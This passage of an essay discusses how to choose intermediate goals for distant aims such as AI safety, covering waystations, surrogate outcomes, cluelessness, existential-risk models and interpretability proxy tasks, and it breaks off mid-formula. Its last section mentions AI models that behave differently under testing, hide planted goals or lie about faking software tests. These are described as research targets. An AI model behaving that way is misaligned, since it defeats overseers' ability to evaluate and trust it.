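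Muehlhauser thought there might be even less agreement than a few years earlier, perhaps because more people had joined the discussion. Agreement also seemed to him harder to reach in AI than in pandemic preparedness. His grants therefore went mostly to research that might clarify the goals, to the few goals he considered clearly worthwhile, and to training people. He advised individuals to build skills and credibility so that they could help when the most important decisions came.

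Hilton was surprised to read that setting intermediate goals was so hard. He had seen hardly any of the basic exercises he would expect, such as listing plausible goals or working through scenarios. When he asked at several research organisations, people repeatedly told him that nobody was doing this. He had found it fairly easy to make progress himself, and thought few longtermists would object to his goal of well-equipped decision-makers.

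Muehlhauser answered that people had done a fair amount of this work in private, but that it had usually failed to convince anyone who didn't already sympathise with its conclusions. Even Hilton's goal was disputed, with some objecting that it would do harm and others that it wouldn't make much difference.

They seem to be talking about two different tasks. Listing sensible goals is fairly easy, as Hilton says, and a workshop can get a group to agree on a list. Showing a sceptic that a goal on the list would lower the risk is much harder, because it takes evidence that nobody has and that a workshop can't supply. Hilton's method worked for carbon partly because everyone involved already knew that lower emissions meant less warming. In AI governance, people were still arguing about what would lower the risk.

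To choose without settling the argument, Hilton's guide recommends robust options, meaning those with a low chance of failure across many scenarios and assumptions, even if they aren't the best in any of them. For AI, this would favour goals that help whether progress is fast or slow, which might include better security at AI companies. These may also be the goals that critics dismiss as not decisive.

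In October and November 2022, the think tank Rethink Priorities sent a survey commissioned by Open Philanthropy to 229 people with knowledge of the subject, and 107 replied. Rethink Priorities asked them for their theory of victory, how they would feel about funding for each of 53 possible intermediate goals, and how likely they thought an existential catastrophe from AI was. It shared the results on request instead of publishing them.

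The survey is now mainly of historical interest. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and governments soon became far more willing to discuss AI policy. A member of the survey team later wrote that the report was still a good overview for people who knew the basics, but that readers might notice some odd omissions. The survey's list of goals began to go out of date within weeks, whereas the British government can set a carbon budget 12 years ahead and expect it to remain relevant.

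### Waystations

Two more recent accounts start from intermediate states that people might want to reach, and leave the choice of policies for later. In *Paths and waystations in AI safety*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) first defines success. "Victory" is getting the main benefits of superintelligent AI without losing control of it. "Costly non-failure" is keeping control but giving up some of those benefits, which he would accept if victory proved too difficult.

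He then uses a simple model to work out what success requires. Imagine AI capability as a single line. Each developer has a capability frontier, which is the most powerful system it has built so far, and a safety range, which goes up to the most powerful system it could build safely. The aim is to keep the frontier inside the range. Three things help:

- Safety progress extends the range.
- Risk evaluation shows where the frontier and the edge of the range are.
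- Capability restraint stops the developer from going past the edge.

With several developers, it isn't enough for one of them to be careful, since competition may push the others to take greater risks.

The model gives people a reason for choosing one sub-goal over another, which a bare list does not. For example, someone who proposes a new test for dangerous abilities can say that it improves risk evaluation. But Carlsmith adds a fourth factor, how well civilisation works in general, which includes health, education and trustworthy institutions. Almost any good cause could count as AI safety under that heading, so it does little to narrow the choice.

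Carlsmith uses "waystation" to mean an intermediate state that can serve as a main goal for present planning. His examples include a global pause on frontier AI development, a large advance in understanding what happens inside AI systems, and a coalition of countries that take safety seriously. He also calls them milestones, though most have neither a measure nor a date. People can combine waystations into routes. The leaders of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that is very pessimistic about AI, favour a global pause followed by enhancing human intelligence, so that smarter people can work on making AI safe. Another route relies on automated alignment researchers, AI systems that would help people make more advanced AI safe. Carlsmith later wrote a separate essay about this second route, which he thought had a real chance of success but could also fail in many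 ways.

His test for a good waystation is that it should be clear why the path becomes much easier from there. A pause does not obviously meet this test, because it gives people time but somebody still has to say how they will use it and how the pause will end. One reader, Chris Leong, suggested distinguishing the waystations that are also an "endgame", where the existential risk from AI is negligible for long enough that humanity can plan its future carefully. A two-year pause is clearly not an endgame, but one that could last for generations might be.

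Carlsmith plans only as far as safe access to a minimal form of superintelligence, and doesn't try to plan a good future beyond that. This is similar to Hilton's advice about the next 30 years, except that Carlsmith's endpoint is an event that could come much sooner or much later.

### Viatopia

In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), William MacAskill defines viatopia as "an intermediate state of society that is on track for a near-best future". He thinks we can often recognise a good intermediate position without knowing the destination. For example, people lost in the wilderness may not know which way to go, but they know to climb to higher ground and look around.

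MacAskill proposes viatopia as an alternative to both utopianism and Popper's piecemeal approach of solving urgent problems one at a time. He rejects utopianism, which aims at an ideal society, because every generation has had confident ideas about the perfect society that later generations found appalling. He sees a lot of merit in the piecemeal approach but doesn't think it will be enough during the transition to superintelligence. Many huge problems will arrive together, and people will have to decide, for instance, whether to speed AI up to cure diseases or slow it down to become wiser and safer first.

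MacAskill describes viatopia by borrowing an idea from the philosopher John Rawls, who listed "primary goods" that rational people want whatever else they want. MacAskill suggests that a society might have primary goods too. His provisional list includes material abundance, scientific knowledge, the ability to avoid war, and very low levels of catastrophic risk. He also wants society to keep a wide range of futures open and to make decisions in ways that let better arguments win out over time.

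This is a reasonable answer to people who say that nobody can plan for a future they can't describe. It would work as the vision at the top of one of Hilton's plans, and it could attract wide support because it doesn't depend on a particular idea of the good life. It is less useful at the plan's lower levels, because nobody can observe whether a society is "on track for a near-best future", and very low catastrophic risk is just as hard to confirm. The items can also conflict. Faster technological progress may bring abundance sooner but raise the risk of catastrophe, and the list includes no rule for how much added risk to accept for earlier abundance. This is more or less the question of whether to speed up or slow down, which MacAskill thought the piecemeal approach couldn't settle.

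### Which step to take first

Once people have a set of steps, they have to decide where to start. In *Research as a stochastic decision process*, the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt (2018) worked out an answer for research projects in which every step has to succeed. He used to begin with the easy parts, then find a fundamental obstacle in the hard part and have to throw away most of his work.

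Suppose that a project has two steps. Step A takes 6 months and succeeds 90% of the time. Step B takes 3 months and succeeds 20% of the time. The project needs both, they can come in either order, and the team stops if one fails. If the team starts with A, it always spends 6 months on A and has a 90% chance of going on to B. The expected time is

6 + 0.9 × 3 = 8.7 months

If it starts with B, it always spends 3 months on B but has only a 20% chance of going on to A:

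3 + 0.2 × 6 = 4.2 months

The whole project has a 0.9 × 0.2, or 18%, chance of success whether the team starts with A or B. But a team that works through many such projects would spend about 48 months per success if it always started with A, and about 23 if it always started with B.

The general rule follows from the same comparison. Let t be the time that each step takes and p its chance of success. Starting with A is cheaper when

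t_A + p_A · t_B < t_B + p_B · t_A

Collecting the terms for each step and dividing by both times gives

(1 − p_A) / t_A > (1 − p_B) / t_B

Since 1 − p is the chance of failure, the rule is to start with the step that has the highest chance of failure per month. For A this is 0.1 / 6, or about 1.7% per month. For B it is 0.8 / 3, or about 27%.

A longer list of steps can be put in order by comparing two neighbours at a time. Swapping them doesn't change the expected time spent on any of the other steps, so the comparison above shows which of the two should come first. Repeating this for each pair of neighbours orders the whole list from the highest chance of failure per month to the lowest. Steinhardt thought that with more steps one would have to compare every possible order, of which there are more than 3.6 million for ten steps.

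The rule assumes that a team learns whether a step has failed only when the step ends. Steinhardt also considered failures that can appear at any moment. The failure rate of a step is then ln(1/p) / t, where p is its chance of success and t is the time it takes, and the step with the highest rate should come first. The two versions usually agree, but they differ in one of his examples, where an easy task takes 30 minutes and succeeds 90% of the time, and a hard one takes 4 hours and succeeds 40% of the time. The easy task should come first if failures appear only at the end, but the hard task should come first if they can appear at any time, because the team will probably discover a failure before the 4 hours are up.

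It can be better still to look for a cheap test of the risky step before doing it properly. Steinhardt's example is to download a few thousand items from a dataset and inspect them before setting up the whole thing. Suppose that a two-week trial of step B would expose half of the failures. The expected time falls to

0.5 + 0.6 × 3 + 0.2 × 6 = 3.5 months

because the team now has a 40% chance of giving up after two weeks instead of three months.

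These probabilities are guesses, as Steinhardt says of his own, and he sorts tasks into rough categories instead of trying to be exact. In the example, the team could be badly wrong about B's chance of success and still choose the right order, because B should come first unless that chance is above 95%.

### When to begin with easy wins

The rule can contradict the common advice to begin with easy wins. If the team starts with step A because it will probably succeed, it could report good progress after six months but would have learned little about whether the project will work. Choosing steps because they are easy can also lead to streetlighting, which means working on a problem because it is easy to make progress on rather than because it matters most.

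The same mistake could be far more serious in work on existential risk. Someone who favours a pause followed by human enhancement could spend ten years on the biology and only then discover that no major government would agree to a pause. They would do better to test the politics first, perhaps by seeking a narrow agreement between two countries. If the negotiation failed, they should find out why before dropping the plan, because one failure would not show that a pause is impossible. Steinhardt warns that people tend to conclude from one failed attempt that the whole approach doesn't work, although they may have tried only a tiny fraction of the ways to do it.

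Easy wins make sense if they are valuable on their own. If step A would be worth six months of work even if B failed, the team will do A whatever happens. Starting with B then takes 3 + 6 = 9 months, while starting with A still takes 8.7 on average, because the team can skip B in the 10% of cases where A fails. The easy step should now come first, though only by a small margin. Barak's argument about insurance is strongest for sub-goals of this kind. An easy win may also bring in money or allies that make the hard step more likely to succeed, which the simple rule leaves out because it treats the probabilities as fixed.

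Sometimes one step has to come before another. A country can't enforce a limit on emissions until someone can measure them, even if it is certain that the measuring will work. If a team has to finish the risky step last, it can still investigate that step early.

A deadline can also change the answer. If the project has to finish within eight months, neither order works, since the two steps together take nine. Two teams working at the same time could finish in six. They would stop after three months if B failed, so the expected team time would be 6 + 0.2 × 3 = 6.6 months, compared with 4.2 for doing B first. People who expect very capable AI soon may decide that finishing earlier is worth the extra team time.

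## When progress on a sub-goal counts as progress on the goal

Steinhardt's rule applies to projects in which every step must succeed, so a team that finishes all the steps has finished the project. With a distant aim, however, people can fully achieve a sub-goal and end up no closer to the aim, or even further from it.

### The condition

Suppose that an action changes a sub-goal by a, and that each unit of the sub-goal changes the final outcome by b. The action may also affect the outcome in ways that bypass the sub-goal. If d is the sum of those direct effects, the total effect on the outcome is

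ab + d

An improvement in the sub-goal is progress on the real aim only if this total is positive.

For example, a school wants its pupils to earn more as adults, so it tries to raise their test scores. It replaces group projects with test practice, and the average score rises by 10 points. Suppose that each point adds $30 a year to adult earnings, but that the pupils also get worse at working with other people, which costs them $500 a year. In hundreds of dollars, a = 10, b = 0.3 and d = −5, so the total effect is

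10 × 0.3 − 5 = −2

The school has met its target, and its pupils will earn $200 a year less.

The school learns about the 10 points within a year, but nobody will know the other two numbers for decades. More frequent tests wouldn't help, because they would measure *a* more accurately but not *b* or *d*. More practice could make things worse, because if doubling it doubles both the gain in scores and the damage, the pupils lose $400 instead of $200.

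It is also easy to get b wrong. Rich parents may help their children get both higher scores and higher salaries, even if the scores don't raise the salaries. Someone who compared pupils would find that high scorers earn more, and might conclude that b is large when it is close to zero.

### Surrogates

Medical researchers have long faced this problem. A cancer trial may take years to show whether a treatment helps patients live longer, so researchers often check whether tumours shrink. Statisticians call an early outcome a surrogate when they use it to estimate the treatment's effect on a later one.

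In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a condition for a valid surrogate, now known as the Prentice criterion. Once we know the surrogate, also knowing who received the treatment should not help us predict the later outcome. If tumour size is a valid surrogate for survival, then among patients with tumours of the same size, those who had surgery should live no longer on average than those who didn't. This requires the treatment's whole effect to pass through the surrogate, so that d is zero. It also requires that no hidden cause affects both the surrogate and the outcome, as the rich parents do in the school example.

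A single measure will rarely meet this condition. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, therefore combine several. An education programme might raise wages through mathematics, language and social skills, and someone who measures all three will miss less than someone who measures only mathematics. Their method has three steps:

1. Take data on people whose long-term outcome is already known, and work out how their early outcomes predict it.
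2. Run an experiment and record the same early outcomes for people with and without the treatment.
3. Use the formula from step 1 to predict everyone's long-term outcome. The difference between the two groups' average predictions is the estimated effect.

The prediction is called the surrogate index. In the simplest case, with early effects a₁, a₂ and so on, the estimate is a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + …, without the d term.

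The method assumes that the experiment is a fair comparison, which random assignment ensures; that the early outcomes together meet the Prentice criterion; and that they predict the later outcome in the same way in both datasets. Athey and colleagues illustrate the danger with online advertising. If past advertisements were informative, people who clicked on them probably bought more. A new clickbait advertisement could attract many clicks but produce no sales. Adding a second measure, such as time spent on the seller's website, would probably reduce the error.

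Athey and colleagues tried the index on a Californian job-training programme from the 1980s. In Riverside, an experiment had found that the programme raised the average employment rate over nine years by 6.4 percentage points. They derived the prediction formula from three other places in California, without using Riverside's long-term results. With Riverside's first six quarters of data, the index gave an estimate of 6.1 points. Assuming that the average effect over those six quarters would last would have given 11.7. But the index needed those six quarters, because with only one it gave 1.1.

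They also found that if the early outcomes fail the Prentice criterion and the later outcome can take any value, the data can't rule out any effect, however large, in either direction. If there is good reason to think the direct effect is no larger than c, the estimate is wrong by at most c. In the school example, c would have to be less than $300 a year for anyone to be sure that test practice did more good than harm.

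The two datasets cannot show whether the assumptions hold, so somebody has to wait for long-term results in at least a few cases. Athey and colleagues would like researchers to build a "library" of indices that have worked before. Hidden causes remain a problem, and *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) is one attempt to estimate long-term effects despite them.

### Nine long experiments

The Riverside result is encouraging, but it comes from one programme. Bernard, Lee and Wang (2023), in *Estimating long-term treatment effects without long-term outcome data*, ran a similar test on nine randomised trials in eight developing countries. The trials covered programmes such as cash grants, deworming and psychotherapy, and followed people for 5 to 20 years. For each trial, the team hid the long-term results, estimated them from earlier surveys and compared the estimates with the actual results.

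The average true effect was 0.105 standard deviations, a unit that puts outcomes as different as income and school attendance on one scale. The estimates were too low by about 0.05 on average, so they captured little more than half of the effect. Programmes with larger true effects usually had larger estimates too, but this did not hold in one of the nine trials.

Bernard and colleagues give two likely reasons. The surveys probably missed some of the ways the programmes helped, such as by improving social skills. The prediction formulas also pulled predictions towards the average, which shrank the difference between the groups. The team suggests treating such an estimate as a reasonable lower bound on the true effect, but that is too generous for a single estimate. The errors had a standard deviation of about 0.09, so if they follow a bell curve, nearly three in ten estimates were too high.

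The estimates were also misleading because they looked more precise than the actual long-term results they were meant to predict. Their standard errors were on average 52% as large, because the index leaves out much of the random variation in people's lives.

Perhaps the most useful finding for anyone choosing a sub-goal is that the error in the estimated effect didn't clearly depend on how well the early outcomes predicted the later one. In some cases they predicted it very well, with a correlation of up to 0.92, and in others hardly at all. A measure can accurately predict who will do well in life and still miss whatever the programme changed. So showing that countries with a certain feature have been safer, for example, isn't enough to justify making that feature a sub-goal, since it may not be what makes them safe.

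The errors seemed to grow with time, as one would expect, but the evidence was too weak to be confident of this. Researchers are also more likely to follow up programmes whose effects they expect to last, which makes long-term effects look easier to predict than they are.

### When the short run points the wrong way

Mistaking harm for benefit is more serious than underestimating a benefit. Technology companies have unusually good evidence on how often that mistake happens, since the largest run more than 10,000 experiments a year, most of them short. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports what 26 experts from online platforms and universities agreed on after a day of discussion.

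Most of them thought an effect rarely changes from good to bad over time. A Netflix review of 200 experiments found that decisions made after two weeks would have matched those made after two months in 95% of cases. The simplest surrogate, the same measure taken earlier, was often hard to improve on.

The exceptions, though, involved changes that affected how much people liked the service as well as what they clicked on, and the effect on liking took longer to appear. Facebook switched off some of its filters against low-quality content for a random group of users. Clickbait and pages full of advertisements had the largest effects. After a month these users were more active by most measures and viewed about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active than everyone else. YouTube saw the opposite when it made "trashy" videos less prominent. People watched 0.5% less after three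 weeks, but more after three months.

Sigerson and colleagues conclude that companies need at least some long experiments to validate a surrogate. Even a good surrogate may work only for the kind of change it was tested on, so a formula based on tests of notifications could be very misleading about a new way of ranking posts.

This is fairly good news for sub-goals that lead to a result within a few years, but it helps much less with extinction. To estimate b in the same way, researchers would need records of many civilisations, including some that had died out, and they have only one, which still exists. They can't build the index or run the long experiment that would test it, so for existential risk, b and d have to come from theory and judgement.

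### Cluelessness

A more radical objection is that d could be far larger than ab if it includes everything else that an action causes, for as long as there are people. Feedback on the sub-goal would not show whether d is positive or negative.

Sam Hilton argued that most attempts to do good fail unless people get quick feedback, so the best actions for the long term might be among the few whose benefits people can demonstrate now. A reader replied that short-term projects also have long-term effects, which probably outweigh the short-term ones. He saw no reason why feedback on the short-term effects would help anyone predict the size of the long-term ones, or even whether they would be good or bad.

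Philosophers call this problem cluelessness. Greaves explains in *Cluelessness* why the effects of an action don't fade with time. Suppose you stop to help an old lady across the road, which delays other people by a few seconds. Some of them will conceive a child that day, and a few seconds are enough to change which child it is. Everything that child and their descendants do then depends on your having stopped.

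We can't expect the good and bad effects to cancel out either. If an action has n independent effects, each equally likely to be +1 or −1, the typical size of their sum grows with the square root of n. For a million effects it is about 800, so if the help itself was worth 1, it would hardly matter to the total.

Greaves thinks this kind of ignorance is harmless when we have to choose. Before you stop to help, you have no more reason to think that helping will lead to a worse child than to a better one. The two possibilities therefore cancel out in the expected value of helping, and the benefit to the old lady still counts in its favour.

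The philosopher James Lenman objected to this kind of reasoning because treating unknown possibilities as equally likely can lead to contradictions. If you know only that a book's cover is a single colour, the chance that it is red could be one half, because it is either red or not, or it could be one divided by the number of possible colours. Greaves replies that this is much less of a problem than Lenman thinks.

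She is more worried about what she calls complex cluelessness, where we have good reasons to think each option would have the better long-term effects and it isn't clear how to weigh them. For example, economic growth lets countries afford to spend more on safety, but it may also bring dangerous technology sooner. We can describe both tendencies in advance, so we can't assume that they balance out. A charity could measure incomes every year for decades without learning which tendency is stronger.

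This challenges Barak's third premise, that some nearer goals make success at the distant aim more likely. One response is to estimate both tendencies as well as we can and choose the option that comes out best, which Greaves allows may be right. But that choice would depend on estimates that feedback from the sub-goal can't improve, and getting feedback was the reason for choosing a sub-goal.

Greaves has suggested responding to cluelessness by choosing projects that aim at the long term from the start. This gives people a better reason to expect a long-term benefit, but they lose quick feedback unless the project has steps they can check along the way.

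A reasonable compromise is to prefer narrow sub-goals over broad ones. It is easy to think of ways faster growth could make a catastrophe more likely, but much harder to think of ways cleaner air in schools could. This means only that nobody has yet found a strong argument that d is large and negative, not that d is small. A critic could look for such an argument.

### Conditional trees

If b rests on judgement, it would help to know which nearer events should change that judgement. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes a method for identifying such events, which the Forecasting Research Institute developed and tried out on AI risk.

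The team interviewed 21 experts and 3 superforecasters from the institute's existential risk tournament. Each first estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. They then named earlier events that they thought were at least 10% likely and would change their estimate considerably, and gave the new estimate they would hold if each event happened. The team calls the result a tree because, in a diagram, the events branch towards extinction or away from it. The team turned the answers into 75 questions with precise conditions for yes and no. Eight superforecasters then judged how likely each event was and how much the answer to each question would change their minds.

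The best questions could change a forecaster's mind substantially and have a realistic chance of either answer. Suppose a forecaster puts the risk at 10%. Question A has a 1% chance of a yes, which would raise the estimate to 50%, while a no would lower it to 9.6%. Question B has a 40% chance of a yes, which would raise the estimate to 16%, while a no would lower it to 6%. Question A could move the estimate further, but on average it would move it by only 0.8 percentage points, compared with 4.8 for question B.

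Among questions that will have an answer by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the most popular AI questions on two forecasting websites. The best question overall was whether AI would cause deaths on a large scale and draw an ineffective response. Learning the answer would remove an average of 6.3% of a superforecaster's uncertainty about extinction, compared with 0.28% for the best of the popular questions.

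So even the best question would leave almost 94% of the uncertainty in place. The figures are also rough, since they come from eight people who spent at most a minute on each question. Both the experts and the superforecasters wanted to know whether AI had done concrete harm, but the experts seemed more interested in whether researchers had managed to make AI share human aims.

An informative question can still make a bad sub-goal. McCaslin and colleagues required only that the events in a tree be informative, not that they cause or prevent extinction. Revenue from deep learning, the technique behind modern AI, was one of the best indicators, presumably because high revenue would suggest that AI was advancing quickly. But a government could lower that revenue with a tax and leave the danger unchanged. Conditional trees are therefore more useful for finding out what would change people's minds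 than for deciding what to do.

That could still be valuable where people disagree as much as they do about AI. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a related project in which one group put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 20% and the other at 0.12%. The two groups looked together for questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would change their views the most. Agreeing on such questions in advance makes it harder for either side to explain the answers away.

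### Lowering this century's risk

Longtermists often adopt the much larger sub-goal of lowering the risk of an existential catastrophe this century. Humanity can't have a long future if it dies out first, so this sub-goal seems bound to serve the long term. In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2023) uses a simple model from Ord to show that how much it is worth depends on what happens in later centuries.

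Suppose that every century of human life has the same value v, and that each brings the same risk r of extinction. A century counts only if humanity survives it. The chance of surviving i centuries is (1 − r)ⁱ, so the expected value of the future is

v[(1 − r) + (1 − r)² + (1 − r)³ + …] = v(1 − r)/r

With Ord's estimate of 1 in 6, that is only five centuries' worth.

Now suppose that people cut this century's risk by a fraction f and leave later risks alone. The chance of surviving this century rises from 1 − r to 1 − r + fr. Every later century depends on surviving this one, so the expected value becomes

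v(1 − r + fr)[1 + (1 − r) + (1 − r)² + …] = v(1 − r + fr)/r

Subtracting the first value from the second leaves fr · v/r, which is fv.

Cutting the risk by a tenth is therefore worth a tenth of a century, and removing it completely is worth one century, however high the risk is. When the risk is higher, a 10% cut is more likely to save humanity, but humanity can also expect less time afterwards, and the two effects cancel exactly.

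The result changes if this century is special. Suppose that the risk falls to s in every century after this one. Those who survive this century can then expect 1/s centuries, counting this one, instead of 1/r. The future is worth v(1 − r)/s without the action and v(1 − r + fr)/s with it, so the gain is

frv/s

If f is 0.1, r is 1/6 and s is 1/10,000, the gain is about 167 centuries, compared with 0.1 centuries if the risk never falls.

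In terms of ab + d, the sub-goal is the chance of surviving this century, and the action raises it by 1/60 in both cases. Only b differs, because it is 6 centuries if the risk stays at 1 in 6 and 10,000 centuries if the risk falls. Two people could agree on how much safer a project makes this century and still disagree by a factor of more than 1,600 about how much good it does.

In practice the projects are smaller. If ten billion people live in each century, a project that cuts this century's risk by a trillionth of its size is worth about a hundredth of a life in the first case and 17 lives in the second. The choice between funding that project and malaria nets could easily depend on which case is right.

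### How long the danger would last

The hypothesis that existential risk is high now and will become very low if humanity survives this period is called the time of perils. The danger need not end exactly when this century does. If it lasts N centuries, counting this one, *High risk, low reward* gives the gain as

fv[1 − (1 − r)ᴺ] + fr(1 − r)ᴺ⁻¹ · v(1 − s)/s

The first part is the benefit during the dangerous period, which is at most fv. The second part is the benefit of reaching safety, which shrinks quickly as N grows because humanity must also survive all the other dangerous centuries. The following gains, in centuries, assume a 10% cut in a risk of 1 in 6.

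| Length of the dangerous period | Later risk 1 in 100 | Later risk 1 in 1,000 | Later risk 1 in 10,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 century | 1.7 | 16.7 | 166.7 |
| 2 centuries | 1.4 | 13.9 | 138.9 |
| 5 centuries | 0.9 | 8.1 | 80.4 |
| 10 centuries | 0.4 | 3.3 | 32.4 |
| 20 centuries | 0.1 | 0.6 | 5.3 |
| 50 centuries | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Thorstad compares this to a person who has a 20% chance of dying each day. If the danger lasts for a weekend, they should try hard to survive it. If it lasts for a year, they will almost certainly die whatever they do, so they might as well enjoy the time they have.

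The later risk must also be extremely low for humanity to have the enormous future that longtermists describe. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* gives the example of a 0.001% risk every thousand years, which would leave only a 0.0045% chance of surviving a billion years. A constant risk would have to be about 1 in 2 million per century to leave a 1% chance of surviving that long.

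Even without a time of perils, the gain can be large if later centuries are worth more than this one, for example because more people will be alive. If the risk stays at 1 in 6 and value grows in proportion to time, a 10% cut is worth 0.6 of the present century. If value grows with the square of time, the figure is 6.6, and if it grows with the cube, it is 109. Value could grow with the cube of time if people settled space in every direction at once. Thorstad doubts this, since demographers expect the population to shrink, and the expansion would have to start soon to make much difference.

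Making the reduction permanent helps surprisingly little. Cutting the risk in every century by 10%, from 1 in 6 to 15%, is worth only two-thirds of a century, because a 15% risk per century still ends the future quite soon.

### Arguments for and against a time of perils

The usual argument for a time of perils comes from the astronomer Carl Sagan. He argued that technology has given humanity the power to destroy itself before it has the wisdom to use that power safely. Civilisations that become wise in time will survive, and should be fairly safe afterwards. Ord similarly hopes that humanity will mature and acquire virtues such as patience and unity.

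Thorstad objects that nobody has explained how this would lower the risk by nearly enough. Getting from 1 in 6 to 1 in 10,000 means dividing the risk by more than 1,600. If a country with 5% of the world's people started to care about everyone's safety as much as its own, it would have 20 times as many people to protect. That is a good reason to spend more on safety, but it falls far short of what the hypothesis requires. And if risk is high today because of new technology, we might expect more powerful technology to raise it further.

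A second argument is that people value safety more as they get richer, because another car or holiday adds less to their lives while their lives become more valuable to protect. In Leopold Aschenbrenner's mathematical model, a society that divides its resources in the best way eventually moves enough of them into safety to push existential risk towards zero. The risk rises at first and then falls, as some economists think pollution does when countries grow rich.

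Thorstad considers this one of the best arguments for a time of perils, but he has two doubts. First, the danger in Aschenbrenner's model comes from how much people consume, while most of those who worry about AI and engineered pandemics think it comes from technology itself. Safety technology can be dangerous too, since a machine that pushes asteroids away from Earth could also push them towards it. Second, real societies don't divide their resources in the best way. Each country would prefer the others to pay for the world's safety, and voters may not care much about people in the distant future.

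The second doubt seems more serious to me, but it also gives longtermists a sub-goal. If Aschenbrenner is right that the resources could be enough, persuading governments to spend them well would help end the dangerous period.

Others expect safety to come from settling other planets, since a disaster on one would spare the rest. This would work well against asteroids and volcanoes. But Ord puts the total natural risk at only about 1 in 10,000 per century, and a few colonists on Mars would be little protection against a hostile superintelligence or a pathogen that people can carry between planets. Settlements many light years apart might be safer, but we are thousands of years from building them, which is far too long for the dangerous period to last.

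Ord's figure for natural risks gives some support to the hypothesis. For most of history people had no technology that could destroy them, so a risk of about 1 in 10,000 is at least possible. But to return to that level, people would have to remove almost all human-made risk while keeping the technology.

Thorstad leaves out the argument that matters most to people who work on AI, which is that advanced AI could end the dangerous period by putting one actor in charge who can manage every other risk. He says it raises too many questions for one paper. This is a large gap because, of these arguments, only this one describes a mechanism that could plausibly lower the risk within a century or so. It also explains why the danger and the safety might arrive close together. But an actor with that much power could impose a permanent dystopia.

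None of these arguments shows that a time of perils is likely. But a longtermist doesn't need to think so. If there is a 1% chance that the risk will fall to 1 in 10,000 after this century, and a 99% chance that it will stay at 1 in 6, the expected gain from the 10% cut is

0.01 × 167 + 0.99 × 0.1 ≈ 1.8 centuries

This is 18 times the gain without a time of perils. Thorstad's model therefore greatly weakens the case for lowering this century's risk, but defeats it only for someone who thinks a time of perils extremely unlikely. The reply's weakness is that nearly all of the 1.8 comes from the 1%, which nobody can check. Masrani's complaint about adjustable numbers applies here too.

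The model also suggests that this century's risk may be the wrong sub-goal even if there is a time of perils. Suppose that people could cut the later risk by 10%, from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 11,111, and leave this century's risk at 1 in 6. The gain would be

5/6 × (11,111 − 10,000) ≈ 926 centuries

This is more than five times the gain from cutting this century's risk by the same fraction. The work might consist of designing institutions that stay careful for thousands of years, and nobody alive today would find out whether they did.

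## Proxy tasks in AI safety research

The AI systems that worry safety researchers most don't exist yet, so nobody can test a safety method on them. Researchers have to work with today's models and hope that what they learn will carry over. In December 2025, people in one part of the field argued openly about how to choose that work.

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside AI models. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers called activations, passes them through many layers of calculation, and then predicts the next word. Its developers can read every number but don't know what most of them mean. Many researchers hoped to reverse-engineer models completely so they could check directly whether a model was planning to deceive people.

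Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind used to work towards completely reverse-engineering models. On 1 December 2025, it announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that this was no longer its goal. Nanda had already told the podcaster Robert Wiblin that the most ambitious version of interpretability was probably dead. One obstacle is that when a researcher switches off a component to see what it does, other components may take over part of its job, which makes the result misleading.

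The team argued that most interpretability researchers who want to reduce the risk from AI would achieve more by working on problems where they can check their progress. It didn't say that reverse-engineering was impossible or that everyone should stop trying. It believes that long-term progress usually breaks down into shorter steps, and that research with feedback moves faster for the same effort. Both beliefs are close to premises in Barak's argument, and the team thinks they would hold even if artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work, were 20 years away.

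### From a distant aim to a task

The team's distant aim is for the arrival of AGI to go well. The team derives a "North Star" from this aim, which is a nearer goal that would clearly help, and then a proxy task that researchers can try on today's models. For example, people will need to know whether future models are safe, but tests can't show this if a model behaves well only during tests. The North Star is therefore to stop models from acting differently during tests. The proxy task is to take a current model that does this and suppress the difference.

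| North Star | Proxy task on today's models |
| --- | --- |
| Stop future models from acting differently in tests | Suppress this behaviour in a current model |
| Find hidden goals in powerful models | Give a model a secret goal and ask researchers who don't know it to find it |
| Detect deception by future models | Catch current models lying in ordinary use, such as about having faked a software test |
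| Control what a model learns from flawed data | Train a model on data where every example contains a misleading clue, and stop it from learning the clue without changing the data |

Google DeepMind judges a proxy task by asking whether success on it would make researchers believe they had made progress towards their long-term goal, or "North Star". If it would not, they need a different task.

A lie detector shows how a task can fail this test. Suppose you think there is a 20% chance that a new detector would catch strategic lies by future models. You try it on a benchmark where the lying models openly write "I should lie now". A detector that would work in future has a 90% chance of passing, but one that wouldn't has an 80% chance, because the lies are so obvious. After a pass, the probability that the detector will work is

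0.2 × 0.9 / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.8) ≈ 22%

You have learned almost nothing from the benchmark. If you instead use subtler lies, which a good detector catches 70% of the time and a bad one 10% of the time, a pass raises the probability that the detector is good to 64%, even though a good detector is less likely to pass this test than the easy test.

Those percentages are guesses about models that nobody has built, so answering the team's question still takes judgement. But researchers who answer it have to say what they expect to learn before they spend months on a task. The team also criticises its own examples. In the hidden-goal experiment, the researchers could search a set of training documents. A small fraction of these were obviously suspicious, so some researchers found the goal with little more than a clever text search. That might not work on a model whose goal nobody had planted.

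Sometimes there is no good proxy task. Future models might reason in lists of numbers instead of words, and detecting deception in them could be extremely important. But the team is too unsure what these models would look like to study the problem productively now, and it thinks waiting is usually best in such cases.

### What sparse autoencoders taught the team

The team's main evidence comes from its own 2024 work on sparse autoencoders. A model represents far more concepts than it has neurons, so each neuron helps represent many of them. *The Story So Far*, a 2026 overview on the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives a simplified example in which neurons 1 and 2 firing together mean "cat", 1 and 3 mean "chair", and 2 and 3 mean "bread". You couldn't tell from neuron 1 alone whether the model was processing cats or chairs.

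A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller AI that tries to separate the concepts. It approximates a model's activations x as a sum of directions d, each multiplied by a strength f:

x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ

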